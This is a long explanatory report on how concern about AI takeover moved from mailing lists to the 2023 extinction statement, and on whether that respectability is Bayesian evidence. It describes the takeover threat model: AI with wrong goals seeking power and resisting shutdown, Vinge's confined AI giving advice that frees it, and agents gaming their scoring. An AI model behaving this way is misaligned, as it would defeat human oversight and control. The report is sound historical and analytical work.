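# How concern about AI takeover became respectable, and whether its respectability is evidence

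## What does it mean for a claim to become mainstream, and how could that be evidence?

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over the human future against human wishes. The worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Around 2000, people discussed it mainly on a few mailing lists. In 2023, leading AI scientists signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and in 2026 US senators were debating the risk.

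This report is about how the idea that AI might take over spread so far, and whether its spread should make anyone more inclined to believe it. Both questions require defining some terms.

An existential risk here means a risk of human extinction or of equally permanent and severe disempowerment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 for outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", as quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page. Many existential risks have nothing to do with AI.

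Policy documents often use the term "loss of control" instead of takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that people who use the phrase typically have in mind takeover by capable systems that are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what their developers, users or society intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term more broadly, counting passively ceding control as a loss of control alongside cases where AI systems actively undermine it. If people willingly handed over their decisions one at a time, they could lose control without anything that looks much like a takeover.

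The argument behind the concern goes roughly like this. People will have the ability and strong incentives to build AI systems that plan and act better than humans at work that confers power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. Developers cannot fully specify what such a system should pursue, so they train it on approximations, and it may learn the wrong goal. For example, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to keep itself running, gather resources and resist correction, because these help with almost any goal. If such systems succeeded on a large enough scale, humanity would permanently lose control. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument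 into six premises. He treats the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as a separate premise, the last of the six.

### Three senses of "mainstream"

Calling a claim "mainstream" can mean that most people believe it, that the relevant experts believe it, or that experts and officials can assert it in public without losing standing. From here on, "respectability" means the third of these. The three often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse.

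Genetically modified (GM) food is a good example of the public and experts disagreeing. The Pew Research Center surveyed US adults and, separately, members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. KVPR (2015), a radio station, reported that 37% of the public thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 88% of the scientists. The association's members work in every branch of science, so many of them are not specialists in food safety, but the 51-point gap is large enough to allow for that. TIME reported that 57% of the public in the same survey thought GM food was unsafe, so this was a mainstream belief even though most scientists rejected it.

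Experts can also hold beliefs they are afraid to voice, though this is harder to document. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, invited 4,603 psychology professors to an anonymous survey about ten conclusions that their peers had named as taboo, and 470 answered at least part of it. The more confident professors were that the taboo conclusions were true, the more reluctant they were to speak openly about them. Tenured professors reported as much fear of the consequences as untenured ones. For each of the ten conclusions, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false, so the survey did not uncover a secret consensus. But it suggests that an outsider who counts only public statements may misjudge the balance of opinion in a field.

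There are also claims that anyone in a field can defend at a conference even though most of the field does not hold them. One is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe branches at each measurement and every possible outcome occurs in some branch. No one loses a career over many worlds today. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* describes a 2025 survey of physicists by the journal Nature, which received over 1,100 responses. Only 15% favoured many worlds, while 36% favoured the older Copenhagen interpretation. Only 24% of respondents thought the interpretation they had picked was correct, and the rest regarded it as adequate or as a useful tool.

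Respectability is the easiest of the three to see from outside, because it produces signatures, hearings and official reports. That visibility also makes it easy to mistake for belief. *Why They're Worried* (2023) describes interviews with some of the experts who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the training of powerful AI systems. The letter focused on existential risk. A few of the interviewees shared that focus, but many, including the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, cared far more about problems that AI was already causing. Their signatures show what they were willing to support publicly, but not how likely they thought extinction was.

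Respectability hasn't settled the argument either. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, opens with a list of prominent people who have voiced the concern, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. He then argues that the leading defences of a crucial step fail. He grants that power may well be useful for many goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that an agent would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity, since agents usually care about several things at once. Money, for example, would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank. The concern is also not fully accepted in some policy circles, where, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, people often treat loss of control as speculation, close to science fiction.

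### How a warning becomes evidence

To judge whether respectability is evidence, we need a way to measure evidence. Philosophers use the word "credence" for how probable a person thinks a claim is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlsmith, for example, had a credence of about 0.05, or 5%, that an existential catastrophe of the kind he described would happen by 2070.

It is convenient to restate a credence as odds: the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 5% is 0.05 against 0.95, or odds of 1 to 19. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, then tells a person how to revise those odds after an observation:

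odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however striking the observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes the ratio as the degree to which a hypothesis surpasses its negation as a predictor of the data. People tend to forget the comparison with the negation.

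Suppose a colleague tells a commuter that the bridge on the way to work is unsafe. This is testimony, an assertion that others use as evidence that it is true. Before hearing it, the commuter thinks that about 1 in 100 bridges of this sort is unsafe, so the starting odds that this one is unsafe are 1 to 99.

Suppose first that the colleague is cautious about making claims. She would notice and mention a real fault 60% of the time, and would raise a false alarm over a sound bridge 2% of the time. Her likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 2, or 30, so her warning moves the odds to 30 to 99 and the credence to about 23%. Counting bridges gives the same result. Out of 1,000 bridges, 10 are unsafe, and she warns about 6 of those. She also warns about roughly 20 of the 990 sound ones, so about 6 of her 26 warnings are correct.

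Now suppose the warning comes from an alarmist. He would warn about an unsafe bridge 90% of the time, more often than she would, but he would also warn about a sound one 60% of the time. His ratio is therefore 1.5, and the commuter's credence rises from 1% to about 1.5%.

| Colleague | Warns if unsafe | Warns if safe | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Credence after a warning | Credence after silence |
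|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 2% | 30 | 23% | 0.4% |
| Alarmist | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% | 0.25% |

(All the rates are invented for illustration.) The two colleagues give the same warning, but it is twenty times stronger as evidence when it comes from her than from the alarmist. He has the better record of catching real faults, but his warning is weaker evidence because he would so often say the same thing about a sound bridge. The last column shows that his silence is more reassuring than hers, because he so rarely keeps quiet.

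Even after the cautious colleague's warning, the bridge is probably fine, but few people would drive over it. A claim can be worth examining even when it is probably false. Suppose an inspection costs £2,000 and would reliably catch a fault, and a collapse would do £10 million of harm. At the original credence of 1%, the expected loss is £100,000, so the inspection is worth paying for even before anyone gives a warning. The alarmist may still do some good by reminding people that the bridge exists. That raises its salience, which is how readily a subject comes to mind, regardless of the evidence about it.

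Much of the official language about AI takeover gives reasons of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and that some think it likely enough to merit attention given how severe the outcome could be. Someone who put the chance at 1% could agree with that and fund research for that reason. So funding and hearings could increase even if nobody had come to think takeover more likely, though they would also increase if many people had.

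### Three answers

On one view, the respectability of concern about AI takeover is evidence that the danger is real, because informed people examined the claim and were persuaded. These people understand the technology and had professional reasons to keep quiet, so they would have been less likely to accept the claim if the danger were not real. The likelihood ratio is therefore above 1, and how far above depends on who was persuaded and by what.

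The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives this answer mixed support. It found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. One would expect this if learning about the subject persuades people, but also if people who were already worried were more likely to read about it. The survey also notes that some very well-informed people were not persuaded. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, considers it effectively zero.

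Others would say that respectability is noise, because attention follows fashion. People often treat the fact that others believe something as a reason to believe it, which is called social proof, and news coverage attracts commentary that keeps a subject in the news. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a public debate in which competing groups interpret, exploit and politicise claims about AI's future, while the media circulate expert and lay views that shape wider opinion. If that process would have made the idea respectable whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the idea's respectability should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. This can happen even when everyone acts sensibly, because in a cascade people reasonably copy those who spoke before them, which can produce a long list of endorsers from very little information.

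The most hostile answer is that respectability counts against the claim, because interested parties promote it. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising how capable it is, and talk of future catastrophe can draw attention away from present harms. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) cites a June 2023 Atlantic article by Matteo Wong whose headline, "AI Doomerism is a Decoy", expresses this suspicion. Interested parties are easy to find in Thorstad's list of organisations that devote significant resources to existential risk from AI. The list includes the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as nonprofits and research centres whose work depends on people taking the risk seriously.

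But an interest in promoting a claim does not by itself make the promotion evidence against the claim. If a ferry owner would call the bridge unsafe whatever its condition, his warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, and commuters should ignore it. The ratio is below 1 only if he is more likely to give the warning when the bridge is sound. Something similar could be true of AI, since perhaps companies that truly feared their products would keep quiet or stop building them, and only companies that thought them harmless would use the danger as advertising. That is a specific claim about how companies behave, and it needs its own evidence. Without that evidence, the hostile answer reduces to the claim that respectability is noise. Many other people have a financial interest in denying the danger, and anyone who discounts interested testimony has to discount theirs too.

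The three answers can all be true at once, since different endorsers may have had different reasons, and a single likelihood ratio has to account for the mix of reasons. The ratio also varies from person to person. Someone who has already studied the arguments and experiments that persuaded the experts may learn little more from knowing that the experts were persuaded.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate can illustrate the size of the disagreement. If the spread of the concern has a likelihood ratio of 2, a figure chosen only for illustration, the credence rises to 9.5%. At a ratio of 1 it stays at 5%, and at one half it falls to 2.6%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to over 10%, which more than doubles the odds. That was a year before the 2023 statement, so the statement didn't cause the change.

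## Who held the idea before 2023, and how was it received?

Most of the argument that AI could take over was in print by the early 1990s, but for another twenty years few scientists with a reputation to lose would repeat it.

The idea that machines might take over is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, begins with Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and urged people to destroy them all. Alan Turing cited Butler in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, one of two BBC radio talks he gave in 1951. He argued that once machines could think they would soon outstrip human abilities, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In the other talk he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". Readers still disagree about how serious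 he was. In 2004 Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called this vision of the future "comic-strip stuff".

The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, and Good did not write it as a warning. The blog post *The last invention* suggests that the later turn from hope to fear may reflect a change in people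 more than in the prospects.

By 1970 Good was more worried. Some people had proposed switching off the power, and he replied that the machine could recommend older men as its operators because they did not fear losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and proposed an association for that purpose.

In 1993 the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented the idea at a symposium sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and listed human extinction among the possible results. Vinge used "singularity" for the point after which existing ways of predicting the future would fail. He also argued that nobody could safely confine such a machine. He reasoned that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than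 his jailers would have years of his own time to devise helpful advice that would also free him.

Vinge also predicted how people would receive the idea. He thought sceptics would get good press until computers matched the brain's raw power, and that the singularity would then become a commonplace idea as it approached. Few forecasts of the idea's respectability have a date on record, and this one has held up fairly well. However, impressive computers could make the idea commonplace even if no takeover followed, so the forecast's success is only weak evidence for the rest of his paper.

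Sceptics in 1993 had a fair complaint about the predicted dates for ultraintelligent machines. Good had thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and Vinge acknowledged that enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. But a poor record on dates is much weaker evidence about whether people could control such a machine once they built it.

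### Mailing lists, blogs and a small institute

During the 1990s much of the discussion took place on the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991 and attracted people who hoped technology would transform human life. Muehlhauser credits it with many ideas that Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so outsiders could not read or criticise the reasoning.

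Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes its original mission as building safe advanced AI. Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving AI to have almost absolute physical power, but he believed its designers could make it "Friendly", meaning reliably benevolent towards humans. The institute later turned from building AI to studying its dangers, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

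Yudkowsky also ran his own mailing list. From 2006 he wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human reasoning started by the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 he launched the discussion site LessWrong. These sites attracted readers interested in probability and cognitive bias who then began arguing about AI. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else, and Hanson remained unconvinced.

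Bostrom pursued the same questions at the University of Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. In a 2003 paper he imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to make paperclips. It could make more of them by converting the Earth into a factory and stopping anyone who tried to interfere. Asking for exactly one million paperclips might not help, because the machine could never be certain it had counted correctly and might turn the planet into equipment for checking. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom developed this point in 2012 and added that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not necessarily make a machine kinder.

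These new arguments improved the case. Good and Vinge had explained how a machine might become powerful enough to escape control, and Bostrom and Omohundro added why a machine built for a harmless purpose might have reason to. But this did little at first to make the idea more respectable. *The Singularity* (2012), a post on a philosophy blog, reported that some people still treated the idea with derision, but suggested that attitudes were improving.

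### What made it fringe

People could publish on the subject, but mostly in places AI researchers had no need to read. Bostrom's 2012 paper appeared in the philosophy journal Minds and Machines, Omohundro's in the proceedings of a small conference on general AI, and a chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) in an edited collection of essays on the singularity. Yudkowsky's institute published his main early papers itself, without journal peer review. In a long analysis of the singularity in 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers observed that Good's article had gone largely unappreciated and that most later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute. He thought the idea's speculative flavour might explain why academics resisted it.

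Research councils did not pay for this work, so it depended on wealthy individuals. Pueyo (2018) reports in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil started an annual Singularity Summit with the institute in 2006. The association with Kurzweil probably made the idea somewhat less credible to scientists. He expected the singularity to arrive in 2045 and go well, so anyone who warned about AI could easily sound like a believer in a technological paradise.

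The astronomer Martin Rees wrote a book about unlikely catastrophes, *Our Final Century* (2003). But Burden et al. report that in it he placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven.

In 2008 and 2009, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, convened leading researchers to consider AI's long-term future. According to Pueyo, the participants were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than of human-level AI, although some recommended further research. So by 2009 experts could at least discuss the subject at a professional meeting.

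### The endorsements of 2012 to 2017

In 2012 Rees co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its main topic was the dangers of AI. Rees need not have changed his mind about Kurzweil's timetable to do this, since a danger can be worth studying even if it is improbable. None of the three founders was an AI researcher, so the centre gave the idea the prestige of Cambridge and of Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, but no new technical evidence.

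Over the next five years the idea acquired much better-known supporters.

| Date | Document or remark | What it asserted |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek | Dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake |
| July 2014 | Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* | A machine much smarter than humans could end up deciding humanity's fate, and controlling it is an unsolved problem |
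| October 2014 | Elon Musk, in public remarks | AI is probably the biggest existential threat |
| January 2015 | Bill Gates, in written answers | Superintelligence will be a concern a few decades after machines take over many jobs |
| January 2015 | Open letter from the Future of Life Institute | Research on making AI robust and beneficial is important and timely |
| January 2017 | Asilomar principles, from a conference run by the same institute | Developers should plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and strictly control self-improving systems |

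The 2014 article contained the bluntest sentence of the period. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes it as saying that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and "Unfortunately, it might also be the last." The open letter was much milder and did not mention takeover or extinction. In a longer accompanying document, the institute discussed systems that surpass humans at most cognitive tasks. It wrote that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of building one was negligible, and that a system choosing the best way to finish a task would have reason to avoid being switched off. A researcher could agree with all of this and still think takeover very unlikely.

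Bostrom's book was an intellectual contribution. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal Futures, judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. But its main arguments had already appeared in papers that few AI researchers had read, and the main change in 2014 was in the audience. Hawking was among the most famous scientists alive, and he, Musk and Gates could put the subject on front pages. Unlike the other three, Russell was an AI researcher and a co-author of the field's standard textbook. He had begun speaking about the danger in 2013, before Bostrom's book came out.

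AI results mattered too, mainly by making the subject feel less remote. The 2014 article pointed to self-driving cars and to a computer that had won the quiz show Jeopardy!. Neither result showed that a machine would resist control, but both made it harder to say that AI did not work. Commercial interest was also a form of endorsement. When *Superintelligence FAQ* takes up the complaint that superintelligence sounds like science fiction, it first cites Google's $400 million purchase of the AI company DeepMind, which had asked Google to set up an ethics board. That is a good answer to someone who doubts that serious people think about the subject, but it does not show that they are right. (How much weight such endorsements deserve is a later question.)

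The endorsements brought money. In January 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and Brundage notes that $1.5 million of it went to a centre led by Bostrom. Some commentators distrusted the idea's respectability almost at once. Pueyo mentions some who suspected Musk of protecting the industry by getting ahead of a public backlash against AI.

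Many people remained unconvinced. In the same month as the open letter, a commentary in GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) said that "The singularity is science fiction" and that nobody had yet built a system that was even a little intelligent. It argued that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, displayed only the intelligence of the people who made it. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared worrying about dangerous superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

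Ng compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a possible problem that nobody needs to work on yet. His objection depends on a forecast about the pace of AI, so rapid progress could undermine it without any change in the argument that AI might take over. The same is true of GBH's remark that existing systems had no intelligence. Neither objection addressed what Bostrom and Omohundro had said about the goals of a capable machine.

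### From mockery to polite indifference

These documents show what famous people would say in public. The memoir of a student who joined the University of Montreal in 2013 shows how researchers spoke to one another. The student had chosen to study deep learning, the technique of training large, many-layered neural networks, largely because of the risk of human extinction. The worry had become urgent after a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. On learning of such advances, the student went from thinking that human-level AI was a century away to thinking it was a couple of decades away. Hinton did not draw that conclusion at the time, and he, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, all played down the danger.

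The student arrived in Montreal unsure whether the experts had good reasons for not worrying, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought much about it. Most hadn't thought much about it. When labmates discussed superhuman AI over drinks, the student predicted it would "eat the earth", and they reacted as if this were crazy. After *Superintelligence* came out, Bengio, one of the student's supervisors, put the public concern down to people reading too much science fiction. He criticised the coverage on the group's mailing list, the student objected, and 66 replies followed, 11 of them from Bengio.

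In an email from that argument, which the memoir reproduces, the student complained that the research document behind the 2015 letter lacked urgency, and guessed that its drafters had toned it down to win wider support. If so, the concern became respectable partly because the document claimed less. The student also believes that researchers engaged with the subject only because journalists had made them feel they had to defend their field. Bengio soon softened his view and came to think that a few people should probably work on the problem, though other problems were more pressing.

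By about 2016, people mostly responded with politeness instead of mockery. When strangers at conferences heard that the student worked on preventing AI from killing everyone, they would say this was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. The student compared this to being treated like a cult member. This is one committed advocate's recollection, written years later, and other laboratories may have been different. But it describes how a claim can become acceptable to voice well before many listeners believe it.

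It also became possible to work on the problem without discussing takeover. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, described how ordinary learning systems might cause accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. The worry about badly specified goals was old, but the paper stated it in terms that a machine learning researcher could test. The first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine learning conference took place around the same time.

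A research field grew up around such questions, and part of it dealt with shutdown. As Burden et al. explain, a machine given too little reward for being switched off will resist it, while one given too much will try to get itself switched off. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind released simple grid-based games that tested for problems such as damaging side effects and exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The best learning algorithms of the day did badly on them. These new results bore directly on the argument because they showed trained systems pursuing the wrong thing, but they came from toy settings in which no system could threaten anyone.

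Money and institutions followed. Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI safely. Open Philanthropy helped launch a centre under Russell at Berkeley in 2016 and granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. But the field remained small, and Burden et al. count only hundreds of people working on it.

Some of those people attacked the original case. Bostrom's scenario had relied partly on a sudden leap in AI capabilities, and the researcher Paul Christiano argued that a powerful technology usually follows slightly worse versions of it. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, questioned whether the machines people build will seek power just because most possible goals would lead a machine to do so. He pointed out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but engineers do not choose designs at random. Burden et al. conclude that the case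 remains at least plausible and is better for the scrutiny, partly because Christiano had also described how people might lose control gradually, with no sudden leap. They want the field to grow, so they are not neutral judges, but its researchers have published objections to its founding argument, which was not possible on the private mailing lists of the 1990s.

AI systems improved quickly throughout this period. A DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and in 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could add numbers, summarise documents and write essays without separate training for each task. This generality was new, and closer to what Good had described than a program that could only play a board game. The progress had not yet changed many minds. Even Burden et al., who thought the danger urgent, wrote that such language models reasoned inconsistently and were generally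 not much use for practical tasks.

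## What changed in 2023?

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could answer questions, write essays and correct code for anyone with an internet connection. A more capable model, GPT-4, followed on 14 March 2023. Eleven weeks later the heads of three leading AI companies and two of the three best-known pioneers of deep learning signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI.

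### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose it if the laboratories would not agree. The laboratories were to use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would oversee.

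The same institute had organised the much milder letter of 2015. This time the signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. They also asked about propaganda and lost jobs. Many of their proposals were ordinary policy, such as new regulators, liability for harm and watermarks for AI-generated material.

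The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that institute staff wrote the letter, dated 22 March, after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations concerned with AI. The other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. The institute had meant to check the names before publicising the letter, but someone shared it on social media early and people added false signatures. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the false names included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute then began verifying each new signature.

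On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute soon counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, and by August 2026 the total had reached 31,810.

Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the letter. *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (Metz, 2023) reported that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit his job there. Eliezer Yudkowsky also declined, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. His Time magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), conceded that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but called for a complete shutdown. He wanted nuclear-armed countries to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs. The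 article came up at a White House press briefing, whereas twenty years earlier he had made his case mainly on mailing lists.

No laboratory complied with the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies went on to build more powerful models, some with access to the internet. But the letter brought the question of losing control of AI to a much larger audience.

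### Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google, where he had been a vice president and engineering fellow. He wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, which had improved faster than he expected. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* notes that he thought Google had acted responsibly. He worried about misuse as well as takeover, and Fortune (2023) quoted him on how hard it would be to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things.

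Many famous people were already warning about AI, including Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger. But the Associated Press observed in *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) that insiders' concerns were attracting particular attention.

Four weeks later, many of those insiders signed a one-sentence statement, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May. The signatories wanted the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The statement included no probability of extinction and no policy proposal.

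Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, had convinced major industry figures to make their concerns public. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false names that had embarrassed the organisers of the pause letter. Its press release gave no total, but in its newsletter the following week the Center put the number of signatories in the hundreds. A Brookings Institution commentary, *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), also described the signatories at the statement's release as hundreds of prominent people.

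Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on OpenAI's GPT models, also signed. Other signatories included AI professors at Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology. A company head could sign the statement without changing what the company did, which was not true of the pause letter.

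Meta's leaders did not sign. The company's AI leaders called fears of existential risk "ridiculous", according to OODA Loop's summary of a 2023 article by the journalist Will Douglas Heaven.

### Why so many people spoke at once

ChatGPT let people see for themselves how capable AI had become. Until then, anyone wondering whether machines were becoming generally capable had to trust researchers, who disagreed, or enthusiasts, whose predicted dates had often been wrong. Now a journalist or a senator could give the machine a task and judge the answer. This weakened Andrew Ng's comparison of fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because capable AI no longer seemed so remote. But using a chatbot couldn't show anyone whether a much more capable system would try to take control. For that and the rest of the argument, people still relied on reasoning or on experts.

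The people voicing concern had also changed. When Stephen Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates spoke up in 2014 and 2015, sceptics could answer that none of them did AI research. They couldn't say that about Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with LeCun for the methods behind these systems. Sceptics now had to argue, as LeCun did, that the two were mistaken about their own field's future.

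Speaking about the risk also became easier. Hinton's silence before he resigned shows that even a very eminent researcher could feel constrained by his job. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble to the Center's statement, which said that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that the short statement was meant to open up discussion. After Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed, employees of their companies could voice concern about extinction without contradicting their bosses.

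Suppose ten researchers all privately think the danger is serious. One will say so whatever the others do, a second will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth. All ten end up speaking. But if the first keeps quiet, nobody speaks, even though their opinions are the same. So a small change in one person's circumstances, such as a resignation, can set off a sudden run of warnings.

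Critics thought people were catching the fear from one another. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told Heaven that "Ghost stories are contagious." The people in the example, by contrast, already had the fear and stopped hiding it. Both probably happened in 2023, and an outsider can't easily tell which from the list of names.

None of these changes had been enough alone. GPT-3 was a striking advance in 2020, but few people outside the field used it, and researchers had mostly been polite to the famous endorsers of 2014 and 2015 without being persuaded. When experts gave their warnings in 2023, the public had already seen the technology, and each warning made the next one easier to give. Heaven wrote that in six months the conversation had gone from chatbots that wrote funny sea shanties to AI that could cause human extinction. The order of events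 fits this explanation, but it can't establish how much each influence contributed.

### Distraction, speculation and self-interest

Some of the first objections to the pause letter came from researchers it cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had worked on a well-known 2021 critique of language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, released by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argued that AI was already causing harm, and that this harm resulted from the choices of people and corporations. They therefore wanted regulators to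 concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

After the extinction statement, the journal Nature made a similar complaint in an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The fullest version came from four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argued that governments pass only so many laws each year and researchers can study only so many problems, so a global priority necessarily takes attention from something else, such as surveillance, disinformation or the effect of AI on workers. The aims may also sometimes conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could make AI less transparent and help monopolies.

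The Future of Life Institute replied that the concerns were "not mutually exclusive", and mentioned its own support for rules on present harms. That shows that one organisation can care about both, but not that a busy legislature will. Swoboda and colleagues offer better evidence. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the evidence for distraction is weak, though they allow that some trade-offs may exist. (One of them works for the Future of Life Institute.)

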